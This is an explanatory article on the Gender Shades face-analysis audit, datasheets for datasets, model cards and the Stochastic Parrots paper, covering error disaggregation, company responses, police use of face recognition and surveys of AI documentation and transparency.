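# Gender Shades, Datasheets for Datasets and Model Cards: the auditing and documentation work behind the Stochastic Parrots school of AI ethics

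## The three papers, their authors and the later school

"The Stochastic Parrots camp" is a loose name for a group of AI ethics researchers. They hold that the harms AI products already do to people need the most attention, that much of this harm starts in the data, and that the companies behind the products should be accountable for it. The name comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on language models by Bender, Gebru and colleagues. Later that year, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), the camp's institutional home.

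Some of the same people had already written three narrower papers. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, and Gebru tested whether commercial face-analysis products worked equally well for everyone. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed a standard description for every dataset used in machine learning. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a similar short document for every finished model.

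### The 2021 paper and the institute

A language model is a program trained to predict text, either the next word from the words so far or a missing word from the words around it. Technology companies had been building larger and larger language models since 2018, and Bender and colleagues asked whether anyone had thought hard enough about the risks. They urged researchers to stop relying on size for progress and to spend money on choosing and documenting the training text. The "stochastic parrots" in their title are language models. Stochastic means random, and a parrot repeats sounds it does not understand. In their view, a language model strings together pieces of language from its training text according to how likely the pieces are to occur together, but "without any reference to meaning".

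Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, later told the history of the 2021 paper in a talk, *On the dangers of stochastic parrots* (Bender, 2022). The paper began as a private Twitter conversation between her and Gebru, and seven co-authors eventually pooled their knowledge to meet a conference deadline of 7 October. The result was a survey and position paper with no new data analysis or experiments. This affects how strong its evidence is, because its argument relies on measurements other people had made, whereas Buolamwini and Gebru had made their own for *Gender Shades*.

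The camp's wider outlook became public in March 2023. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that warns of dangers from advanced AI, had published an open letter calling for a pause in developing systems more powerful than GPT-4, and the letter cited the 2021 paper in support. The paper's four listed authors objected in a reply on 31 March, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. In DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they wrote that the harms of "so-called AI" are "real and present" and follow from what people and corporations do with automated systems. They wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. One of the four, Margaret Mitchell, said more bluntly in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that ignoring "active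 harms right now" was a privilege.

DAIR opened on 2 December 2021, a year to the day after Gebru announced her exit from Google. It started with $3.7 million and planned to earn some income from consulting, according to Tech Brew's *Timnit Gebru debuts DAIR, an AI ethics group* (2021). DAIR's *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute* (2021) lists the funders as the Ford and MacArthur foundations, the Kapor Center and the Open Society Foundation. Gebru's stated aim was AI research that starts from the communities it affects and does not depend on large technology companies. Alex Hanna, a sociologist and another former member of Google's Ethical AI team, directs the research, and DAIR also lists Bender among its people. One DAIR researcher uses satellite images to study how apartheid still shapes where South Africans live, another builds translation tools for Tigrinya and Amharic,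 and several study the working conditions of people who label data for AI companies.

The school also includes people outside the institute. By 2023 Mitchell was chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

### Who wrote what

Gebru is the only person on all four papers. Mitchell, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team with Gebru, was lead author of the model cards paper and co-wrote the 2021 paper. Ben Hutchinson also worked on both. Inioluwa Deborah Raji co-wrote the model cards paper and led the follow-up to *Gender Shades*. Bender wrote none of the three earlier papers, but in 2018 she and Batya Friedman proposed a scheme for documenting language data. Gebru and colleagues describe it as similar to theirs and suggest that makers of language datasets include its questions in their datasheets.

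The published version of the 2021 paper lists only Bender, Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major (a doctoral student in linguistics at the University of Washington) and "Shmargaret Shmitchell" as authors. The last is a pseudonym for Mitchell, whose affiliation is given as "The Aether". According to Bender, Google did not allow its employees to appear as authors. Mitchell still worked there when the final version was due on 22 January 2021. The other three Google co-authors, Hutchinson, Mark Díaz and Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, are not listed.

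Only three of the sixteen people who wrote the three earlier papers, Gebru, Mitchell and Hutchinson, worked on the 2021 paper. Four of the datasheets paper's seven authors give Microsoft Research as an affiliation. A person can want datasheets without wanting smaller language models. The papers have a few central people in common, but whether they also share a logic is a separate question.

### From 2018 to 2021

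*Gender Shades* came out in early 2018. Gebru had done the work on face recognition as a postdoctoral researcher at Microsoft, according to Stanford HAI's *Timnit Gebru* (2022). She and her co-authors posted a first draft of the datasheets paper on 23 March 2018 and revised the questions over roughly two years, partly by watching product teams at two large American technology companies try to answer them. Gebru also joined Google in 2018, intent on changing the system from within, according to Communications of the ACM. The model cards paper dates from the same year and was presented in January 2019 at the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Atlanta. The Stochastic Parrots paper went to the same conference two years later.

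In late November 2020 Google told Gebru to retract that paper or remove the Google authors' names from it. Gebru wrote to colleagues that managers had ordered the retraction without telling her who had objected or letting her discuss it, and on 2 December she tweeted that Google had "immediately fired" her. But Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told staff that Gebru had set conditions for staying, that Google had not met them, and that it had accepted "her decision to resign". Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces Gebru's and Dean's emails.

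Dean also wrote that the team had shared the paper a day before its deadline, though Google required two weeks, and had ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Bender points out that the paper had cleared Google's approval process before submission. Dean does not deny this in his email, but complains that the approval came before the reviewers had responded. His objection about missing research is harder to reconcile with ordinary practice at the company. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, said that reviewers had always checked his submissions for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review, according to MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020). DAIR says on its staff page that Google fired Gebru for raising issues of discrimination in the workplace.

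Google fired Mitchell on 19 February 2021, saying she had copied confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. A source told Axios (*Google fires another AI ethics leader*, 2021) that Mitchell had been searching company correspondence for evidence to support Gebru's claim of discrimination and harassment. The conference, which had accepted the paper on 22 December, published it in March. In her last email to colleagues, Gebru had advised them to think about what pressure could come from outside the company, and DAIR was her own attempt to apply such pressure.

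### Models, benchmarks and audits

A trained model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples rather than rules written by a programmer. To make one that recognises smiles, a developer might collect a hundred thousand photographs, each labelled "smiling" or "not smiling". An automatic procedure then repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside the model until its predictions mostly match the labels. The photographs and labels are the training data. If very few of the photographs show old people, the procedure doesn't warn the developer, and the finished model may do badly on old faces. More generally, Gebru and colleagues argue that a model is unlikely to perform well where the conditions of use differ from its training or testing data.

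Developers test a model by scoring it on examples that were not used to train it. A fixed set of test examples shared by many teams is called a benchmark, and its scores let people rank systems. A benchmark can be lopsided, just as training data can. A smile detector that often fails on old faces will still score well if the benchmark contains hardly any of them.

In this literature, an audit is a test of how a system behaves, usually run by people who did not build it. Suppose a company sells online access to a face-analysis product. The auditor submits photographs for which the right answers are already known and counts the product's mistakes. The auditor never sees the training data or the numbers inside the model, so an audit can show that a product fails, and for whom, but the auditor can only guess why.

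How an auditor reports errors matters as much as the test. Suppose a speech recogniser gets 2% of 900 adult recordings wrong and 40% of 100 recordings of children. That makes 18 errors plus 40, or 58 in a thousand, so the company can truthfully advertise an error rate of 5.8%, but a school that buys the product could expect a rate closer to 40% for its young pupils. Disaggregated evaluation means reporting a separate error rate for each group of people or each condition of use, which here would show the 2% and the 40%.

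Mitchell and colleagues support this practice with examples from older industries. Car-safety engineers introduced crash-test dummies with typically female characteristics only after researchers found that women were more likely than men to suffer serious head injuries in side impacts. Drugs tested only on men had led to overdoses in women, and in 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration required drug makers to break down trial results by groups such as age, race and gender.

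Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that disaggregating results by race or gender requires someone to label every person in the test set, and that it is not always clear how to do this or whether a dataset should contain such labels at all. They recommend labels that people chose for themselves or, if those are unavailable, labels clearly marked as an observer's perception.

### Intersectionality

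Splitting results by one trait at a time can still hide a failure. This follows from intersectionality, the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw's term for the fact that the experience of, say, Black women is not simply the experience of women added to the experience of Black people. Mitchell and colleagues explain it with one of Crenshaw's examples, a failed 1976 lawsuit in which Emma DeGraffenreid accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women in hiring. In their account, the judges noted that the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for factory work, and concluded that it could not have discriminated against Black women. But all the secretaries were white and all the Black factory workers were men. Because the court looked at women and Black people separately, it could not see that a Black woman had no chance of either job.

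The same thing can happen with error rates. Suppose the speech recogniser is tested on one recording from each of 400 speakers: 100 younger men, 100 younger women, 100 older men and 100 older women. It makes only 40 mistakes, 20 on younger men and 20 on older women. The error rate is then 20 in 200, or 10%, for men, for women, for younger speakers and for older speakers. Checking sex and age separately would show no disparity, although the recogniser fails one in five older women and no older men. The difference appears only when errors are counted for each combination of traits. Groups defined by two or more traits together are called intersectional subgroups, and Model Cards recommends that developers report results for them as well as for single traits.

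Together, the papers make three demands on the people who build AI. Gender Shades calls for researchers outside the companies to test products already on sale and publish the errors for each group. Datasheets for Datasets and Model Cards call for anyone who makes a dataset or a model to record in a standard form how they made it, what it is for and where it falls short. Stochastic Parrots, published in 2021, argues that nobody should collect more data than they have the resources to document, even if that means giving up on ever larger language models.

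## Testing products from outside: Gender Shades

Outside tests are useful because a company that sells face-analysis software can choose to advertise a single accuracy figure, or none, and keep its training data secret. None of the three products that Buolamwini and Gebru examined in *Gender Shades* (2018) came with scores on any existing benchmark for the task. But anyone could send photographs to them, so an outsider could test them and publish the results by company name. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, argue that such an audit works best when it names several competitors at once, because each company knows that its rivals have seen the same figures and does not want to be the last to improve. Naming a single company doesn't create this pressure, and keeping the names secret does little to alert the public.

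Buolamwini came to the subject by accident as a graduate student, while working on an art installation that people controlled by moving their heads. According to MIT News, she noticed an apparent bias in the commercial program that tracked their faces. She later told Congress, in *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini* (2019), that face-analysis software had failed to detect her face until she put on a white mask.

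### The benchmark

The test needed photographs of many darker-skinned women, and existing benchmarks had few. IJB-A, a US government dataset meant to be geographically diverse, covered 500 people, only 4.4% of whom were darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. Governments post these portraits online, and all six parliaments rank high for their share of women.

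The two researchers sorted the faces by skin tone rather than race, because racial categories differ between countries and people within one category vary widely in colour. They used the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to judge skin cancer risk and which runs from type I, the lightest, to type VI, the darkest. A dermatologist assigned each portrait its final type. The researchers merged types I to III into "lighter" and IV to VI into "darker", so that a mistake of one step would usually leave a face in the right group.

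The scale lacks detail for darker skin, where the audit most needs it. Buolamwini and Gebru acknowledge that three of its six types can describe people whom others see as white, which leaves three for most of the world. Merging the types into broader groups loses more detail. According to Buolamwini's testimony, the error rate reached 47% for women with the skin types associated with Blackness, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

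### Errors by group

In April and May 2017 Buolamwini and Gebru submitted the portraits to products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a Chinese service owned by Megvii. Each product labelled every face male or female. The table gives the percentage of faces in each group that each product mislabelled.

| Product | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
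| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 10.0 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 12.1 |

Microsoft's average error rate hides large differences between groups. At the rates in the table, its product misclassified about 56 of 271 darker-skinned women, 19 of 318 darker-skinned men, 5 of 296 lighter-skinned women and none of 385 lighter-skinned men. That is 80 mistakes in 1,270 faces, or 6.3%. Darker-skinned women make up 21% of the benchmark but account for 56 of the 80 mistakes, or 70%.

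The results table in Gender Shades appears to have the labels of two rows, PPV and TPR, swapped. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of faces labelled female that belong to women, while true positive rate (TPR) is the share of women whom the software labels female. Microsoft's product labelled about 523 faces female, and about 505 of them belonged to women. That is a PPV of roughly 96.5%, but the table prints 96.5% in the TPR row. The paper's text also explains the TPR figures as the chance that a prediction of "female" is correct, which is the definition of PPV. The headline error rates stand, because Buolamwini and Gebru calculated them from the row that actually gives the share of each group labelled correctly.

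Poor photographs could have produced the same pattern. The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, with more similar poses. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked at South Africa alone, where the portraits were consistent and the members ranged widely in skin tone. Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women there and made no other mistakes. Face++ misclassified 36.0% of them and IBM 33.1%, and neither made any mistakes on lighter-skinned women. There were only about 27 lighter-skinned women, so the perfect scores could be partly luck, but probably not entirely. If Microsoft's true error rate on them had also been 23.8%, the chance of classifying all 27 correctly would be less than one in a thousand.

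### The re-test

On 19 December 2017, IBM, Microsoft and Face++ received a copy of the paper with their names left out, which gave them time to respond before the names became public in February. Security researchers similarly warn a company privately about a flaw before announcing it. IBM released a new version of its product after 66 days, Microsoft after 189 and Face++ after 190.

Raji and Buolamwini ran the benchmark again in August 2018. The gap in error rates between IBM's best and worst groups had fallen from 34.4 percentage points to 16.71, Microsoft's from 20.8 to 1.52, and Face++'s from 33.7 to 3.6. Overall error also fell, by 5.7 to 8.3 points, so the companies had not narrowed the gaps by making the results worse for everyone else.

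The two researchers also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named. Amazon's product misclassified 31.37% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's misclassified 22.5%, while neither made a mistake on lighter-skinned men. This comparison is the best evidence that naming a company makes it act, but it is much weaker than an experiment. Nobody had measured either company in 2017, so both may have been improving too. Kairos is an odd case because its founder had responded publicly to the first audit and seemed to take the problem seriously. Being named may add pressure that knowing about the problem does not, or a small company may have needed more time.

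IBM had meanwhile announced an error rate of 3.46% on darker-skinned women, where Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. The rates differ because IBM's software returned a confidence score with each label, and IBM counted only labels scoring above 99%, while the auditors counted every label. Leaving out uncertain cases usually lowers an error rate, so a figure like IBM's means little without the share of faces left out. IBM researchers Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018) got a result close to the auditors' in *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*. They ran IBM's August 2018 service on their own near-copy of the benchmark, and it misclassified 17.5% of the darker-skinned women.

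That near-copy also shows why a good score on the re-test might mislead. The published paper described the benchmark in enough detail for a company to rebuild it and tune its software to those particular faces. Raji and Buolamwini acknowledge this possibility, and nobody can settle the question without a second balanced benchmark that the companies have never seen.

### Amazon's rebuttal

Matt Wood, who ran artificial intelligence at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, replied a day after the results appeared. In *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, he objected that the auditors had tested the wrong function. Facial analysis guesses attributes, such as a person's gender or whether they are wearing glasses. Facial recognition, which police use to look for suspects, compares a face with stored faces to find out whose it is. In its 2019 *Note to Press*,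 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, accused the press of confusing the two functions.

Amazon recommended that police accept only matches with at least 99% confidence. When it compared parliamentary portraits with a million other faces at that setting, it got no false matches. Wood added that the auditors had used a version from before a major update in November 2018. Amazon tested the new version on 12,000 photographs of people from six ethnic groups and found no significant difference between groups in the accuracy of gender labels.

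Wood is right that the error rate for guessing gender does not measure how often police software will pick out the wrong person. But the recommended setting protects people only if police use it, and the Washington County Sheriff's Office, an Amazon customer, said, "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold." The office later explained that it used the software only for leads and that officers made the decisions, according to Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*. Buolamwini replied to Amazon that customers might still be running older versions, and that the company had said too little about the faces in its internal test. The test's use of ethnic groups is another weakness, because a category such as "African American" covers many skin tones. A product could score equally well across all six groups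 and still fail on the darkest faces.

Direct evidence on recognition came from the US government. A February 2019 study of eleven commercial recognition systems, which Buolamwini cited to Congress, found that skin reflectance affected accuracy more than any other factor it examined. Later that year the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, published tests of 189 algorithms. When checking whether two photographs showed the same person, they wrongly matched Asian and African American faces between 10 and 100 times as often as white ones, depending on the algorithm. African American women regularly had the highest rates of false matches, which can lead police to innocent people. Police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man whose case Aslam, Alsayed and colleagues recall in *CIFA* (2026), after a recognition system wrongly matched him to a surveillance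 image.

These findings support the auditors' wider worry about face software, but they aren't evidence against Amazon's system in particular, since Wood had said that it could not be downloaded for testing elsewhere.

### What causes the errors

*Gender Shades* grouped people by skin tone, but dark skin itself may not cause the software's errors. Buolamwini and Gebru warned that skin tone might instead be correlated with face shapes or styles of dress and grooming that were rare in the training data. An audit like this cannot separate these explanations, so Muthukumar and colleagues edited the photographs. They lightened the skin of 212 darker-skinned women, left the rest of each face unchanged and ran IBM's product again. This corrected the label for only 5 or 9 women, depending on the editing method. When the researchers darkened the skin of 296 lighter-skinned women, at most 2 lost the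 right label.

Muthukumar and colleagues call the effect of skin type "minimal", which may be a little strong. IBM's product initially mislabelled about 37 of the 212 women, and lightening their skin in the images corrected between a seventh and a quarter of those errors. Skin tone may also matter more when a system takes its own pictures in poor light than it does in official portraits. Still, most of the errors in this test had other causes.

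Hair length alone did not seem to explain the errors. Although 29 of 33 misclassified darker-skinned women had short hair, classifiers that received only tightly cropped faces, with no hair visible, still did worst on darker-skinned women. Experiments on a simpler classifier pointed to differences in the lips, eyes and cheeks, and to make-up, which the classifier strongly associated with female faces.

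This affects how the product can be fixed, though it doesn't make the product work any better for the women it mislabels. Adjusting only for brightness would leave most of the errors in place. Training on more varied photographs is more promising, and both IBM and Microsoft suggested that their improvements came from better data.

### The cost of better data

In January 2019 IBM released Diversity in Faces, a set of nearly a million photos from Flickr with notes on each person's appearance, and promoted it as a way to reduce bias, according to Fortune's *Millions of Flickr Photos Were Scraped to Train Facial Recognition Software* (2019). An IBM representative said the company's relationship with Buolamwini had informed the project, Insurance Journal reported in *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon's Wrath* (2019).

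IBM took the pictures from Flickr, a photo-sharing site. The photographers had posted them under Creative Commons licences, which let others reuse them for free, but neither the photographers nor the people in the pictures had expressly agreed to this use. Harvey (2021), in *IBM Diversity in Faces*, found "party", "family" and "wedding" among the most common tags in a sample. IBM offered to remove photographs on request, but NBC News found removal "almost impossible" (Santa Clara University, *Diverse Faces Diverse Lenses*). The company defended the project as non-commercial research that would make facial recognition more accurate (Axios, *IBM trained facial recognition using Flickr images*, 2019). A photographer then began a class action under Illinois's biometric privacy law, which sets damages of $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each intentional one.

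Buolamwini and Gebru had avoided most of this trouble in their own benchmark. A test needs only about a thousand faces, so they could use photographs of public officials. Training takes far more, and ordinary people's photographs are the easiest to get in bulk. Auditors who demand equal accuracy therefore give companies a respectable reason to collect faces. *Gender Shades* mentions that accountability should include consent but sets the subject aside.

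### Should software classify gender at all?

Os Keyes, a researcher at the University of Washington, objects to using software to classify gender at all. For *The Misgendering Machines*, Keyes (2018) read 58 papers on automatic gender recognition and face recognition and found that 94.8% treated gender as binary. Software built that way must mislabel non-binary people, however varied its training data, and Keyes expects it to mislabel many other transgender people. Some researchers have proposed cameras that alert an operator when someone of the "wrong" gender enters a bathroom. If such a system misclassified a transgender person, the result could be a confrontation with the police.

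Keyes argues that errors amount to discrimination when they fall disproportionately on one group, even if a company points out that every algorithm makes some mistakes and that transgender people are a small part of the population. *Gender Shades* makes a very similar argument, and Keyes cites its audit to suggest that transgender women of colour would be at the greatest risk.

But a perfect score on the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark would not answer the objection. Buolamwini and Gebru used the same two labels as the products, assigned them from names, titles and appearance, and admitted that this was a "reductionist view of gender". An audit's error rates can show that a product works better for some groups than for others, but not whether anyone should sell it. By 2019 Buolamwini was telling Congress that labelling faces by gender can take away people's power to define themselves.

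### Police sales and later audits

An audit that succeeds in improving accuracy can also make a harmful product more useful. If recognition software works as well on Black faces as on white ones, police who watch Black neighbourhoods more closely can track the people there more reliably. Buolamwini accepts this. She testified that governments could abuse face-based tools "regardless of accuracy", and asked Congress to halt police use until it had put rules in place. Another witness warned the House Oversight Committee that narrow standards could become "checkbox certification", which would let vendors call a system safe and fair however it was used.

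Campaigners nevertheless used the error rates to oppose the technology. Amazon shareholders cited *Gender Shades* when they asked the company to stop selling recognition software to police. Metz and Singer report in *AI experts question Amazon's facial-recognition technology* that at least 25 prominent AI researchers made the same demand in spring 2019.

The companies changed their policies in June 2020, during nationwide protests for racial equality. IBM left the face-recognition market, Amazon paused police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not let police use its own until Congress passed a law. The timing suggests that the protests influenced these decisions more than the audits did. Two years of published error rates had led companies to improve their products, but Amazon was still defending its police sales in 2019.

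More recent audits look for failures that comparing only the four groups in *Gender Shades* would miss. Aslam and colleagues tested gender classifiers built on two standard research models and divided the results by conditions such as lighting and image quality, as well as by traits such as race and age. Accuracy for the worst group was up to 26.43 percentage points below overall accuracy. The researchers tried several established ways of retraining the models, but none consistently removed the gaps. These classifiers were not commercial products, but the results cast doubt on whether closing a gap on evenly lit portraits fixes a classifier for every setting.

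Other auditors have since tested software that creates faces. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) gave two commercial image generators, one from Google and one from OpenAI, plain requests such as "a person, photorealistic" and collected 3,200 pictures. More than 96% showed people who appeared white. Google's generator produced more women than men, and OpenAI's produced more men than women. Balestri measured skin tone on the newer Monk scale as well as the Fitzpatrick scale, which was developed to describe how mostly white populations react to the sun. An auditor can count a gender classifier's mistakes against known answers, but there is no correct skin tone for "a person", so the auditor of an image generator first has to argue for what a fair mix of faces would be.

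## Making builders document: datasheets and model cards

Buolamwini and Gebru could test face-analysis products only once companies were selling them. They never saw the training photographs and knew far less about the products than the companies did. The case for making builders fill in datasheets and model cards is that people who have to explain their choices tend to think harder about them, and that everyone else can use the answers to choose a suitable dataset or model, or to object to one.

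### Datasheets

Gebru and colleagues took the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a datasheet giving its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. An engineer can look up the voltage a capacitor tolerates without testing it. Datasets had no such standard, so a team could train a product on a set of photographs without knowing where the faces came from.

Their form has seven groups of questions, which follow a dataset from the first idea to its upkeep.

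| Group | Examples of what the makers explain |
|---|---|
| Motivation | Why they created the dataset, and who paid for it |
| Composition | Whether it is a representative sample of something larger, and whether anyone could identify individuals from it |
| Collection | Whether the people in it consented, and how much any crowdworkers earned |
| Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | What they changed or removed, and whether they kept the raw data |
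| Uses | Which tasks nobody should use it for |
| Distribution | Whether they will share it outside their organisation, and under what licence |
| Maintenance | Who will correct errors, and whether there are limits on how long they may keep people's data |

Dataset creators read the datasheet's questions on composition and collection before they gather any data, and answer them once the data is collected. If a team sees early on that it has no good answer about consent, it can still change its plan.

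In response to trials with product teams, Gebru and colleagues reworded questions that invited a bare yes or no and added the group of questions on uses. They also removed a separate section on legal and ethical considerations, because teams were more likely to answer such questions when they came up at the relevant stage of the work. After lawyers reviewed the form, the researchers replaced questions about legal compliance with factual ones. An engineer states whether people knew about the collection and agreed to it, and doesn't have to judge whether the dataset breaks European privacy law. Companies also avoid admitting illegality in writing, which probably makes the form easier to adopt.

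The trials improved the questions, but they did not measure whether teams that filled in a datasheet then built better datasets. Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that makers cannot foresee every use of their data, that the form suits datasets that rarely change, and that filling it in always takes time. They add that makers may lack the race or gender labels needed to find bias, sometimes for good privacy reasons. The form's question about how many people of each group a dataset contains applies only to datasets that identify such groups, so the makers of a face dataset with no skin-tone labels could answer it truthfully without noticing that darker-skinned women were missing.

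Gebru and colleagues oppose automating datasheets, because filling them in is meant to make a dataset's creators reflect on their work. Researchers are now automating model cards. In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026), a language model drafts cards from the material in a model's online repository. When the researchers withheld the paper describing the model, considerably more sections were left empty. Such a tool can collect what developers have already written, but it can't replace reflection that they skipped.

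In *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, Bender and Friedman designed a narrower form for language data. It records the dialect and the age, gender, ethnicity and native language of both the speakers and the people who labelled their words. Bender and Friedman also wanted every paper that uses the dataset to include a summary of 60 to 100 words, whereas a datasheet accompanies the dataset itself.

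### Model cards

A model card describes the finished model in one or two pages. Mitchell and colleagues illustrate its nine sections with a card for a program that detects smiles in photographs.

The card starts with model details, which state that researchers at Google and the University of Toronto built the detector in 2018 using a common design for image software. The intended use section lists entertainment, finding smiling photos and describing pictures to blind people. It rules out detecting emotions, because the people who labelled the training photographs judged only whether a face looked smiling. The factors section lists conditions that might affect performance, including age, gender, skin type, camera and lighting, but the developers could test only age and gender. The metrics section explains which error rates they measured. Evaluation data and training data have separate sections,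 though both came from CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs. The quantitative analyses give the error rates for each group and for combinations such as older men. The last two sections cover ethical considerations and caveats. One caveat is that the test did not cover skin type, so this card could not have revealed the pattern that Buolamwini and Gebru found.

The detector's false discovery rate, the share of its "smiling" labels that were wrong, was much higher for older men than for any other group. Its false negative rate, the share of real smiles it missed, was higher for men in general. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that it may be unwise to use the detector on a diverse group of people, especially for tasks that depend on knowing when an older man is not smiling. They think it could still work in an app that looks for "fun moments" in a photo collection.

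Mitchell and colleagues recommend listing several error rates, since a single one can mislead. Suppose a detector catches 90% of smiles and wrongly reports a smile on 10% of unsmiling faces, whatever the person's age. If 60 people in a group of 100 are smiling, it labels 54 of them "smiling", along with 4 people who aren't. That makes 4 of its 58 "smiling" labels wrong, a false discovery rate of 7%. If only 20 of the 100 are smiling, 8 of its 26 "smiling" labels are wrong, a rate of 31%. The detector is no worse at judging faces in the group with fewer smiles, but its "smiling" label is much less reliable there. People may also disagree about which error matters most. Someone running a surveillance system may care most about missing nobody, while the people under surveillance would rather not be picked out by mistake.

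The other worked example is a program from Jigsaw, part of Google's parent company, that scores how likely people are to find a comment toxic. Real comments make a poor test because some groups attract so much abuse that a word such as "gay" often appears in toxic comments. The testers therefore put different identity words into the same made-up sentences. Version 1 was bad at telling toxic sentences from harmless ones when they contained "lesbian", "gay" or "homosexual". A website that relied on it might have hidden harmless comments by gay people. Version 5, which came after Jigsaw had worked on the bias, treated the words much more evenly.

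Mitchell and colleagues suggest that developers who had to publish a card with every release might catch such faults earlier. That is plausible, but the example doesn't show it, because users had already noticed the problem in version 1 and the card came after the fix.

### Can builders hold themselves to account?

A company that writes its own model card chooses the tests, the groups and the wording, and it may lose customers if the results look bad. The template also lets it keep its training data secret and give only basic details, such as the proportions of different groups. Mitchell and colleagues conceded that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever creates it, and they doubted that any standard would soon be strict enough to prevent misleading cards. They therefore also wanted outside audits, deliberate attempts to make models fail, and better ways for users to report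 problems.

The best reply to the objection is that outsiders can check a written claim. Mitchell and colleagues recommend including public test data so that other people can repeat the tests. They also expect people affected by a model to use its card when they seek a remedy. If a company lists a use as unsuitable and then sells the model for it, a journalist can quote the card as evidence. But this works only if developers fill in the sections that might embarrass them.

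### What developers fill in

Hugging Face is the largest source of evidence on whether developers write model cards. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) examined all 74,970 models that the site hosted in October 2022. They found that 32,111 (43%) had a card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers then used keywords to detect which sections each card contained.

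| Section | All cards (%) | 100 most downloaded models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3 | 81 |
| Limitations | 17.4 | 39 |
| Evaluation | 15.4 | 47 |
| Environmental impact | 2.0 | 9 |

Many of the sections that existed contained little. Only 26.9% of the evaluation sections, or about 4% of all cards, included any results. Those results tended to be a single overall score, without the breakdown by group that was the main purpose of the original template. The real figures may be somewhat higher, because keyword searches miss information that developers put under an unexpected heading. Over time, developers filled in the training section more often and the limitations and evaluation sections less often.

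Environmental impact was the other section on the rise, and software had written 85% of the entries. The tools used to train the models had recorded the models' carbon emissions and added them to the cards. Automation seems to work well for a measurement like this, which requires no judgement from the developer.

Smaller studies found similar gaps. In *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023), a sample of 378 cards had suitable content in only 17% of sections on average. *Automatic Generation of Model and Data Cards* (2024) describes the cards of heavily downloaded models as mostly incomplete, and some as near-copies of other cards. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found that over 90% of 100 cards covered the model's design and evaluation metrics, while about 60% listed uses to avoid, so here too developers described how a model works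 more often than where not to use it. The sample is too small, and the scoring too different, to show that documentation has improved since 2022.

All these studies measure whether information is present, but none tests whether it is true. Even checking for presence by hand is slow. For *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025), four people made about 78,000 judgements to cover 500 models.

Liang and colleagues also tested whether cards affect what users do. A Hugging Face employee on the team wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. The team compared the models' weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after with those of 92 similar models that did not get new cards. Downloads of the 16 models whose cards went up in the second week rose by 29%, with no significant change in the comparison group. Downloads of the 26 models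 whose cards went up in the first week rose by 2.2%, against 2.4% in the comparison group.

Liang and colleagues suggest that Thanksgiving hid an effect in the first batch, but it fell on 24 November that year, within three weeks of both uploads, so it does not explain why the batches differed. At best, the experiment suggests that good documentation attracts users, which would give developers a selfish reason to write it. Download counts don't show whether anyone read the limitations and chose a more suitable model.

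### Large companies

Most of those developers were individuals or small teams. For the large companies, the best measure is an annual index by researchers at Stanford and other universities. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose about their main AI model. The average score was 40, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power behind their models, how people use the models and the models' effects.

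Part of the fall comes from changes to the index. The researchers rewrote the indicators and added companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek. In 2024 every company in the index submitted a report on itself, but in 2025 the researchers had to gather the information themselves for six of the 13 companies. Some companies also became more secretive. AI21 Labs revealed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but withheld all three in 2025, even though it was among the top scorers.

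The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to other businesses. Mitchell and colleagues hoped that buyers would compare model cards and so reward openness, and business customers may be doing this. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a high one.

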